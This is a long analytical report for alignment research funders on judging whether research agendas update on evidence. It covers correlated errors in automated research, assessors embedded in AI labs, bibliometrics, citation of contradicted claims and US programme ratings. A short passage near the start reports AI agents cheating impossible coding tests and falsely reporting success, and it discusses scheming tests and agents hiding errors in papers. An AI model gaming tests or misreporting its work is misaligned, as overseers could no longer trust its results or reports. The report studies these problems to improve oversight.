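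Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, the papers come out favourably with probability 0.8 either way. The likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{0.9 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.8^{10}} \approx 9.9$$

and confidence reaches only about 91%. The chance that the model is scheming is 9%, around ninety times what the reader thought. A hundred more papers of the same kind would barely help, because the ratio can never exceed 10. One good test of the shared theory could be worth more than all of them.

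Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make the problem worse. Copies of one model have the same training, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" when the model under test might see the name.

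Agents can also produce studies much faster than people can read them, so the share of the evidence that anyone has checked shrinks as the total grows. Reviewers under pressure to keep up will probably miss more errors. Agents were already making similar errors in the spring of 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

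In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this, because the first clear sign of an error might be the release of a dangerous model.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. Companies want AI that can do reliable research in biology and many other fields, so they have a strong commercial reason to work out how to check it. The first automated alignment researchers would also need only to match top human experts, which makes their work easier to check than a superintelligence's. And they could run many experiments on oversight methods, which might help people evaluate the conceptual work later. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can check automated research at all, but it is weaker against correlated errors, because a thousand experiments by copies of one model may share a flaw.

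Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies, and neither is ready. One is to train agents on easier tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. But nobody can easily tell whether it has carried over if the harder tasks can't be evaluated. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into easier pieces. Existing methods, including debate, lack a good way to combine the pieces when the errors in them are related.

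Another proposal is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. People could check those few properly. A separate agent would test the new studies by trying to predict the original papers' conclusions from them, although the studies could pass that test and still repeat a mistake that all the original papers share.

The suggestion a funder could act on soonest is a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would measure how many errors get through, a figure no one has for ordinary peer review in alignment.

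### Outside assessors inside laboratories

Much of the most relevant evidence never appears in papers because it is held inside AI companies. In late 2026, two of them gave outsiders more access to it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared these staff to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

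OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a short delay could lead a funder to renew a grant just before a bad result comes out.

These arrangements appear to cover the risks of particular models and how well the companies manage them, rather than the companies' research agendas. An assessor might find that a model deceives its users without learning whether the company's work on deception was misguided, underfunded or ignored. Still, people with this much access could find out something outsiders can't, which is how many internal tests of a method failed before the company published one that worked. A funder or a board could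 ask for that to be included in the agreed scope.

Independence is a separate problem. Goodfire has its own interpretability agenda to defend and has reportedly held talks with OpenAI about a sale or partnership. These interests don't make its findings wrong, but they would make it an awkward judge of whether interpretability is worth OpenAI's money.

Assessors also depend on employees to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

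The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. But under either account, employees who aren't sure where the line is may keep bad news to themselves, so a funder learns less from silence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agenda is failing. If insiders would report a failure 80% of the time, hearing nothing lowers that chance to 17%. If they would report it only 30% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the chance only to 41%.

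## Publication and citation data

Checking papers one at a time, as Navaie did, is slow, so such audits cover only a handful, while databases of publications and citations cover tens of thousands. A funder can use bibliometrics, the study of this data, to see how fast a field is growing, who works with whom and which papers later researchers build on. Most of these measures reveal little about whether anyone is updating. The most useful measure is how researchers cite a claim after someone has contradicted it.

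### Counting safety papers

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva mainly studied how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black people, but also carefully counted the field's papers. Confirmed AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The conferences nearly tripled in size over those years, but that explains little of the rise. At the 2020 share, there would have been only about 100 safety papers in 2025.

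The exact totals are uncertain, but no plausible error rate would explain a 38-fold increase. When Silva had a second language model repeat part of the work, the two models nearly always agreed on whether a paper was about safety or ethics at all, but agreed much less on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count (kappa of 0.46).

The definition of safety research matters more. Silva counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and left out general work on making narrower systems reliable. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition on a similar set of conferences. It found 2,874 purely safety papers, against Silva's 2,182, even though its data lacked the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025)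 used an even broader definition. The most common topic in the 383 papers it reviewed was how systems handle noisy or unusual data, which few alignment researchers would call their subject.

Growth on this scale could mean that safety research is succeeding, since more people use and build on methods that work. It could also mean that safety has become fashionable, with more jobs, grants and public attention, and conference reviewers who now recognise the topic. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 80,814 papers from five conferences and found that major AI topics often stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Safety papers in Silva's data rose from 160 to 1,282 between 2023 and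 2025. They grew about twice as fast as papers on language models, so the growth of that larger topic alone doesn't explain the increase.

A sudden surge in papers doesn't show whether a field is making progress. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, following a real technical advance. But if a field would probably grow this fast whether or not its methods worked, its growth is almost no evidence of progress.

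A count also gives every paper the same weight, whatever its result. Interpretability was the largest topic in Silva's data, with 761 papers. A paper showing that sparse autoencoders perform worse than simpler methods adds one to that total, and so does a paper proposing a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

A funder can learn slightly more from the mix of topics. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva didn't count company reports or forum posts, where much of the work on these four subjects appears, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean they are neglected.

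### The arXiv cap

Many people count preprints instead of conference papers because preprints appear sooner. Most AI researchers post theirs on arXiv, a free online archive. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026) announced the cap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a temporary measure while arXiv decides how to handle papers written with AI tools. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. According to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same period.

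Preprint counts from before and after that date therefore reflect different submission rules. A prolific alignment group might combine two small papers into one, hold a paper back until the next month, or post it elsewhere. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns submitting. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, which may make people more cautious about what they submit.

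The author cap didn't reduce total submissions at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the cap. If alignment preprints dip in 2027, the cap could be the cause, so a funder shouldn't take the dip as a sign that researchers have lost confidence.

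An earlier break came in the autumn of 2025, when arXiv began to require prior peer review for computer science review articles and position papers. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted these types of paper, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. Alignment researchers write many position papers, so this change may have affected their counts more than most. Neither change affects Silva's figures, which cover only conference papers and stop at 2025.

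### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller examined whether researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. Ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as discrimination, while safety researchers have concentrated on keeping more capable systems under control. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on either subject among 102,329 conference papers. Roytburg and Miller then mapped the co-authorship links among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers.

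In 83.1% of the links, both authors were on the same side. Network researchers call this tendency *homophily*. If the authors who worked only on one side had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 51%.

The true divide is probably narrower than that comparison suggests. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors based on their papers, including co-authored ones. Writing a safety paper together makes both people more likely to be labelled safety researchers, so the method itself creates some homophily. To check their result, they shuffled the labels among the authors. But shuffling also removes this effect, so the check can't show how large it is.

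Roytburg and Miller classed half the authors in the network as "mixed" because they had worked on both safety and ethics. The study reports same-side rates of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These are consistent with the overall 83.1% only if every link counted was within safety, within ethics or between the two. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, the overall figure does not show that a large group of people do both kinds of work.

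The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities, compared with 52.9% in networks with shuffled labels. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with safety and ethics, although Roytburg and Miller describe it as a fragile dependence on a small elite. They found better evidence of separation in the fact that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could be connected through a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

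Even a strongly insular field can learn from its results. Interpretability researchers ran many of the tests that sparse autoencoders failed, and people who wanted debate to work found the obfuscated-arguments problem. Co-authorship also doesn't measure what researchers read. Safety researchers could follow every ethics paper closely without ever writing one with an ethics researcher, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge.

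Insularity matters more for assumptions that a whole group shares. If everyone who designs the tests believes that a lie-detector score will influence a company's decision to release a model, nobody is likely to check whether it does. People who study how companies use such scores might check, and many of them work in AI ethics. For a funder, a map of the links between rival safety agendas would be more useful than a map of the links between safety and ethics. For example, it could show whether the people who test a method ever come from outside the group that developed it.

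### The disruption index

Some bibliometric researchers try to measure directly whether a paper changed the direction of its field. The most popular tool is the disruption index, also called the CD index. The idea is that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later researchers will cite the paper without citing the work it was based on. The index for a paper, $t$ years after publication, is

$$CD_t = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

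$N_F$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and $N_R$ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 for a paper that only consolidates earlier work to 1 for one that completely displaces it.

Suppose ten later papers cite an alignment paper. Seven cite it alone, and three also cite something from its reference list. Another ten papers cite its references but ignore the paper. Its index is then (7 − 3)/20, or 0.2. The table shows how easily this could change with no change in the science:

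| Version of the same paper | $N_F$ | $N_B$ | $N_R$ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference list | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0.2 |
| With one very popular reference added | 7 | 3 | 990 | 0.004 |
| With its references missing from the database | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) calculated the index for about 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010, five years after each came out. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Patents showed a similar decline. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, and the average fell because researchers published far more of the less disruptive papers.

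Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that missing reference lists produced the decline. A paper with no recorded references gets an index of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, as in the last row of the table, and such entries were more common among older papers. A bug in the plotting software had left 972,161 papers with an index of 1 out of the charts of the score distribution, although the main analysis still included them. Without them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. Holst and colleagues also looked up 100 random papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 of them did have references.

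The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They pointed out that Holst and colleagues had used a different database, which had about three times as many entries without references. About a fifth of the entries they could match to other records weren't research, and these included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, 48 were also in the original study's database, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

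The reply also reported that a decline remained after removing every paper without references. With an adjustment the critics had proposed, the index fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. Park and colleagues compare this with the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. This fall is still less than a quarter of the one first reported for the physical sciences, though the adjusted figure also accounts for changes in how scientists cite. The index probably did decline, but the original figures overstated by how much.

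Other objections would apply even if the records were perfect. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) reports an argument by Huang and Xie that the index falls automatically as reference lists get longer, as in the second row of the table. *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (2026) studies how scholars could deliberately raise their scores by adding, merging or removing papers. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject all disruption indices because they doubt that citation habits reveal disruption in the ordinary sense.

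Supporters can cite nearly 100 studies that found a decline in disruptiveness. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) inventories this literature. One study it lists covers 463,000 physics papers and uses a measure designed to resist changes in the number of references. Many of these studies share databases and formulas, so they aren't independent. Park and colleagues also point to work that doesn't rely on citation data, which is harder to explain away.

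The disruption index could give its lowest scores to the papers most likely to prompt an update. A paper that shows a method failing will usually be cited alongside the papers that introduced the method, because readers need both, and the index counts those citations as consolidation. The index is also poorly suited to alignment because many important results appear as forum posts or company web pages. If a database includes these without their references, the index will rate them as maximally disruptive.

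### Citations after a claim is contradicted

If researchers update, they should write about a claim differently once strong evidence contradicts it. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis tested this in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (2007). In 1993 two large observational studies linked vitamin E to a lower risk of heart disease. Randomised trials, most importantly HOPE in 2000, then found no benefit. The team sampled articles from 1997, 2001 and 2005 that cited the 1993 studies, and classified each as favourable to vitamin E, unfavourable or undecided.

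Half of the articles from 2005 were still favourable, which is a poor result five years after a large trial. But after adjustment for other differences between the articles, the odds of a favourable citation were about 94% lower in 2005 than in 1997, and they were already about that low in 2001. Many medical researchers seem to have changed their minds quickly, and few of the others had done so by 2005.

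Tatsioni and colleagues found something similar for two other claims. In 2006, about ten years after trials had contradicted an influential paper on beta-carotene and cancer, 62.5% of the articles citing it were favourable. The figure for oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease was 61.7%, though those trials were only two years old. Defenders of vitamin E and oestrogen often argued that the trials had studied the wrong patients or the wrong dose, which may have been a reasonable use of Duhem's point. The favourable articles on beta-carotene didn't discuss the contrary evidence.

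Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared citations to social science papers in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (2021), using three large projects that had repeated published experiments from psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average about 153 more citations than papers that replicated, and the gap didn't change after the failures were published. Only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

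Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a finding is more interesting, and interesting findings attract citations anyway. The extra citations therefore don't show that scientists prefer false results. It is more worrying that only 12% of citations made after a failed replication mention the failure. A paper's citation count can stay high because people are criticising it, but in that case most of the citations would mention the failed replication.

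In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel tracked citations of 98 psychology articles from 2008 that one project had tried to replicate. A failed replication reduced later citations by only 5 to 9% compared with a successful one, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication attempt.

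Citation counts can't show whether an author has a good reason for still citing a paper. Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) therefore read the citing articles in four cases where a large multi-laboratory replication had strongly contradicted a psychology finding. Favourable citations declined a little and unfavourable ones rose a little. Most authors who cited the original didn't mention the replication. Among those who mentioned it and still favoured the original, about half defended their position. Their defences may be wrong, but they respond to the evidence. Authors who never mention the replication may not know it exists.

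In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg showed how a weak claim can gain authority. He studied the claim that a protein called beta amyloid damages muscle in people with inclusion body myositis. This is separate from the better-known amyloid hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg mapped 242 papers and the 675 citations among them that dealt with the claim. Some early papers had data supporting it and others had data against it, but the supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this early evidence.

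Papers with no data of their own then repeated the claim and cited one another, and some cited another paper's hypothesis as if it were an established fact. Greenberg also obtained funded grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health, some of which contained the same distorted citations in support of their funding requests. A funder who relies on the literature review in an application may therefore see only favourable evidence. Asking applicants to cite the strongest result against their method would be an easy precaution, and a reviewer could quickly check whether they had left out an obvious one.

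These studies come from medicine and psychology, and most chose claims because they were famous or because someone had tried to replicate them, so the exact percentages may not carry over to alignment. But the studies do show that researchers can keep citing a contradicted claim for years, so a funder can't assume that a published failure has reached everyone whose work it affects.

### When a leading scientist dies

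Researchers might also stay with an idea because of who leads the field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their small research areas with similar areas whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a scientist died, their collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the area, while everyone else published about 8% more. Many of the newcomers came from other areas and drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the scientists were running journals or sitting on grant committees when they died, so they probably hadn't been keeping rivals out directly. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge these scientists. Outsiders entered the area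 less when the scientist's surviving collaborators were close-knit or controlled important resources.

The change that follows a death suggests that something other than evidence had been keeping promising ideas out. It isn't an update in the sense used here, because a death isn't a research result. If the collaborators publish fewer papers and newcomers publish more by about the same amount, the total will barely change, and a funder who tracks only the total will miss the shift.

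Alignment is young and its leaders are mostly alive, so nobody could repeat this study there soon. Leaders' departures from an organisation are less useful to researchers than deaths, which rarely have anything to do with how well the research is going. Leaders often leave because of a dispute or because the work is going badly, as at OpenAI's Superalignment team. The dispute or the bad results, rather than the leader's absence, could then be the cause of whatever happens next.

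### A contradiction test for alignment papers

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of how alignment researchers cite claims after those claims have been contradicted. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead of citations because they considered citations too noisy, and Silva's models took only titles and abstracts as input. But Tatsioni's design would work for alignment with a few changes.

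A team would start by choosing perhaps ten specific claims that later results contradicted, and recording the date of each contradiction. A suitable claim would be that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features work better on new jailbreaks than ordinary linear probes do, which Google DeepMind's 2025 result contradicted. "Interpretability is promising" would be too vague. The team should choose the claims before looking at any citations, or it may favour those whose citations happen to show a neat pattern. It would also need a comparison group of claims that survived a serious test and have similar ages and citation counts. Otherwise, it could mistake the normal decline in citations as a paper ages for a response to evidence.

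For each claim, the team would collect papers that cite it from the year before the contradiction and later years. It should skip papers from the first six months after the contradiction, because many were finished before it appeared. Alignment researchers have less excuse for delay than doctors did in 2001. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) notes that with preprints, ideas in machine learning now spread in months. For a result from March 2025, the first full year of usable citations ended in September 2026, so the data already exist.

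Two people would then read the passage around each citation, without seeing its date, and record:

- whether the author treats the claim as true, doubtful or false, or cites the paper only for a definition or a piece of software
- whether the author mentions the contradicting result
- if the author mentions it and still accepts the claim, whether the author gives a reason, and whether anyone has tested that reason

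Language models could do a first pass at judging an author's attitude to a claim, but Silva's results suggest caution. Silva's two models agreed well on a paper's broad subject but much less on how central a given concern was to the paper, and judging attitude is probably more like judging centrality.

The study wouldn't have to be very large. If 70% of citations are favourable before a contradiction, the team would need about 90 citing papers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. Adding the comparison group raises this to about 170 papers in each of four groups, or 680 in total. Two readers who each read every paper, at fifteen minutes a paper, would need about 340 hours between them. The team would actually need somewhat more papers, because several papers from one laboratory don't count as independent opinions.

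Ordinary citation databases would miss part of the record, because DeepMind published its negative result as a forum post and many researchers respond to such posts with other posts. The team would have to search the main forums for links as well as count formal citations, and report the two separately. If researchers mention a failure in forum posts but not in conference papers, the news has reached the field but hasn't entered its formal literature.

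The hardest problem is that researchers who update may leave the topic. Suppose 100 papers a year cite a claim, 80 of them favourably. After a contradiction, most researchers move to other topics, and the next year only 25 papers cite the claim, 20 of them favourably. The favourable share is 80% in both years, even though the number of citing papers has fallen by three quarters. The team should therefore also track researchers who supported the claim before the contradiction, and compare the share who still use the method a year later with the same share among supporters of claims that survived. If the two groups abandon their methods at the same rate, the departures probably had little to do with the contradiction.

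## Federal programme ratings and their effect on budgets

Citations can show whether researchers responded to a result, but not whether anyone moved money because of it. Since the 1950s, the US government has tried to tie budgets to results through a series of reforms meant to shift attention from what it buys to what its programmes achieve. *Performance Budgeting* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a consensus that the early reforms failed.

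From 2002 to 2009, the White House budget office used the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART) to grade more than a thousand programmes, including research programmes. Its designers specified what a research programme should commit to in advance, and outside researchers later checked whether the grades affected budgets.

### From annual goals to a single grade

PART built on the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which requires federal agencies to write strategic plans, set annual performance goals and report on their progress. Congress wanted this information to guide spending, but attached no financial penalty to a missed goal.

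The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the President's budget, thought the Act had fallen short. PART therefore judged individual programmes instead of whole agencies, and ended in a verdict. An OMB examiner worked through about 25 questions with the programme's staff, most of them with yes-or-no answers. The questions fell into four sections:

| Section | What the examiner asked | Share of the score |
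|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | Is the purpose clear, and does the design make sense? | 20% |
| Strategic planning | Does the programme have valid annual and long-term goals? | 10% |
| Management | Does the agency oversee the money and try to improve the programme? | 20% |
| Results | Is the programme meeting its goals? | 50% |

A programme with perfect marks in the first three sections and none for results would still score 50 out of 100. OMB used the scores to grade programmes as effective, moderately effective, adequate or ineffective. It rated programmes without adequate measures or data "results not demonstrated", whatever their score.

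The fifth rating put the burden of proof on the programme. *How Credible Is the Evidence, and Does It Matter?* (Heinrich, 2011) quotes an early policy memo in which the Bush administration held that managers who never set up measures to test their programme had failed as surely as managers whose programme was falling short.

A single grade could also hide large differences between a programme's scores. GAO describes a programme that OMB rated "adequate" overall, although it scored 100% for planning and 39% for results.

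### What a research programme had to commit to

Of the first 234 programmes OMB graded, 32 were for research and development. For these, OMB wrote extra guidance, the *Research and Development Program Investment Criteria*, under the headings of relevance, quality and performance.

To show relevance, a programme needed a plan that named the problem, the priorities, the people and money it expected to use, and the intended outcomes "against which success may later be assessed". Outside reviewers would judge the plan at the start and later check whether the original case for the programme still held.

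For quality, a programme had to award most of its money through open competition on merit, or justify doing otherwise. It also needed regular external reviews of its research, at least every three to five years, and a plan for using them in later decisions.

The performance criteria are the most useful to a funder who wants to know whether an agenda is updating. A proposal had to define a "minimally effective" programme and a successful one. It also had to set annual milestones, schedule future decisions and termination points, and highlight any changes from the previous schedule. Each year the programme had to report its performance against the definitions in its proposal.

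Setting two thresholds in advance makes it harder to argue about a disappointing result. A team with a single ambitious target can miss it badly and still call the work promising, but a team that has also defined "minimally effective" has agreed on a level below which the work isn't good enough. Highlighting schedule changes is just as useful, because a termination point that moves back a year at every review will never be reached.

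These rules covered whole programmes, unlike the project milestones of ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk research. Programmes that developed technology for industry also had to plan "off ramps", points where companies might take over the work.

OMB made an allowance for basic research, whose benefits are hard to foresee. It could excuse a basic research programme from stating its public benefits, and accept a description of outcomes together with numbers about how well the programme ran. OMB said it wanted better management, "not … predicting the unpredictable", and did not want researchers to choose safer projects. The allowance didn't mention termination points or external review, so a basic research programme still had to say when someone would decide whether to continue. The numbers about how the programme ran are the weak part, because a programme could process every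 grant application on time while funding an idea that doesn't work.

### The objection to efficiency scores

Under PART, OMB also asked every programme to show that it was becoming more efficient each year, preferably by measuring outcomes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) couldn't find a way to do this for its research and asked for outside help. A National Research Council committee responded in 2008 with *Evaluating Research Efficiency in EPA*, which distinguished two ideas that OMB had treated as one.

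Process efficiency is how well a programme turns money and time into countable outputs, measured for example by the average cost of a laboratory measurement. Investment efficiency is whether the programme is doing the right research, doing it well, and changing course in time when new scientific information arrives. Changing course in this way is close to what this report means by an update. The committee found that none of the measures agencies had proposed or used could capture investment efficiency.

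The committee concluded that scores based on the ultimate outcomes of research, such as lives saved, were "neither achievable nor valid". It reasoned that these outcomes are usually unpredictable, may come long after the research ends, and usually depend on what other people do.

All three problems are worse for alignment research. The outcome its funders care about most is the absence of a disaster, and even a perfect lie detector will prevent nothing if companies ignore its warnings. The committee suggested looking at intermediate outcomes instead, such as better knowledge for decision-makers or a new tool that other people use. For example, a funder could check whether any company has run the detector on a model it was about to release.

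To assess investment efficiency, the committee recommended panels of experts with a wider range of backgrounds than ordinary peer reviewers. It said the panels should judge relevance, quality and effectiveness first, then efficiency. This is sensible, but panels aren't necessarily accurate just because outcome scores failed. A panel of only alignment specialists, for example, would often be judging colleagues.

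The committee also found that OMB applied its rules unevenly. OMB had rejected EPA's proposal to count publications per full-time employee, but accepted the same measure from other agencies.

### Whether the President's budget followed the scores

"Results not demonstrated" was the most common grade in each of the first two years. OMB gave it to 51% of the 234 programmes in the first year and 41% of the 176 new ones in the second. OMB therefore had to propose budgets for many programmes without knowing whether they worked.

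GAO found that PART scores explained at most about 15% of the variation in the first year's proposed budget changes. OMB hadn't promised to follow the scores mechanically, and sometimes had good reasons not to. For example, it proposed extra money for some programmes it had rated ineffective so that they could carry out improvement plans. Only 18% of OMB's recommendations concerned funding, and the rest were about how to design, run or assess the programmes.

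Gilmour and Lewis (2005), in *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, studied the second year. They compared each programme's score with the percentage change in its proposed budget, allowing for its age, its type and several signs of political support. A score ten points higher went with a budget change about four to five percentage points higher. But there were large exceptions. OMB proposed a 16% increase for a veterans' compensation programme that scored only 15 out of 100, and proposed eliminating a programme with the same score that helped states pay to jail some immigrants.

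To check whether the scores simply reflected which programmes the administration liked, Gilmour and Lewis looked at programmes that OMB had scored in both years. A programme's politics should stay much the same from one year to the next, so politics would be a less likely explanation if budgets rose when scores rose. Budgets did rise, by about as much as in the main analysis. The test is not conclusive, though. OMB officials told Gilmour and Lewis that most reassessed programmes had asked to be reassessed, and a programme could raise its score by improving either its documents or its work.

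Gilmour and Lewis then separated the four sections of the score. The table shows how much the proposed budget change rose, in percentage points, with ten extra points in each section:

| Section | Programmes first graded in year one | Programmes first graded in year two |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Strategic planning | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Management | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Results | 2.4 | −0.3 |

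Results made up half the score, but purpose was more strongly linked to budgets. In the first group, the difference between the two links was well within the margin of error. In the second, results had no detectable link to the proposed budget.

Gilmour and Lewis suspect that OMB relied on purpose scores because so few programmes had good measures of results. If so, purpose should have mattered more for programmes without good measures. It mattered more for those programmes in the second group but less in the first, and neither difference was statistically clear. Alternatively, the purpose questions may have left more room for politics. They asked, for example, whether a programme met a real need. An official who thought it didn't would both give it a low mark and want to cut its budget, so the mark wouldn't be the cause of the cut.

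Large programmes also seemed better protected. In the first group, ten extra points were associated with an increase of about 13 percentage points for programmes under $75 million, but less than one point for those over $500 million. The paper's explanation is that large programmes have powerful supporters, so OMB meets resistance when it tries to cut them. In the second group, the gap was about one point and could easily have been due to chance. Still, a foundation should expect something similar with its largest grantee, which probably has the most staff, the most allies and the closest links to the foundation.

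### Whether Congress followed

The President proposes a budget, but Congress decides it. At a 2003 hearing, an experienced member of the congressional appropriations staff admitted that he didn't know what PART was.

Heinrich tracked funding further, for 95 programmes at the Department of Health and Human Services that OMB graded between 2002 and 2007. Three researchers read the assessments and recorded what kind of evidence supported each answer. Most of the evidence was internal and qualitative. Only 9% of programmes offered outside evidence that they were meeting their long-term goals, and 7% did so for their annual goals. About half gave no evidence of how they compared with similar programmes.

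OMB's examiners seem to have considered the quality of the evidence, since programmes with no evidence, or with only descriptions, got lower scores. The attention an agency received in Congress predicted how a programme's funding changed between the year before its assessment and 2008, but neither the scores nor the quality of the evidence did.

Heinrich's analysis didn't detect an effect of grades on funding, but it couldn't have ruled out quite a large one. A grade one step higher was associated with $855 million less funding, with a standard error of $726 million, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of $2.3 billion to a gain of $0.6 billion. Since the average programme's funding rose by $1.1 billion, that range includes both large rewards and large penalties. Measuring changes in dollars also lets a few enormous programmes dominate the result. The study covered only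 one department, whose results are unusually hard to measure.

Other studies that Heinrich reviews disagree about whether the scores influenced Congress. Blanchard used four years of data from across the government and found that programmes with better results scores got more money from Congress, most clearly in 2006. Stalebrink and Frisco examined nearly 7,000 reports of congressional hearings and concluded that Congress rarely used PART in its budget decisions. Together, the studies suggest that the scores had a modest effect on what Presidents requested, but their effect on what programmes received is uncertain.

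By early 2009, OMB had graded 1,017 programmes. The share with "results not demonstrated" had fallen to 17%, and OMB rated only 26 programmes ineffective, two of which had lost their funding. Programmes may have improved, but they may also have learned how to answer the questions, or OMB may have become more lenient. A funder with the same doubt about its own ratings could remove the dates from a sample of old and new grant reports and ask a fresh reviewer to grade them.

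### Goal displacement

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term *goal displacement* for what happens when the means to a goal replace the goal. Laurence Lynn, a scholar of public management, thought the 1993 Act had caused this in federal agencies. It was supposed to make managers concentrate on results, but in Lynn's view it mainly made them concentrate on following its procedures. They produced plans, standards and targets, and evaluators then assessed the quality of those documents.

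Gilmour and Lewis worried that PART was doing the same. An examiner who can't tell whether a programme works still has to fill in the form, and can at least judge whether its purpose is clear and its plan sensible. Staff learn that good plans earn good scores, so they spend more time on plans. This can happen without anyone cheating. The evidence that it happened under PART is only suggestive, because it rests on the same unclear difference between programmes with and without good measures.

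Alignment funders could easily create the same problem by asking for a theory of change. A team can write an appealing one without running a single experiment, and after a few rounds applicants will know what reviewers like. A funder can check for this by reviewing its past decisions. If it has never cut a team with excellent documents and a failed test, or renewed one with clumsy documents and a strong result, it is probably basing its decisions on the quality of the documents.

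### What replaced PART

The Obama administration dropped PART and instead asked agencies to choose a few high-priority goals and track progress on them. Congress put a similar system into law in the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010. Agencies took over more of the evaluation work from OMB's examiners.

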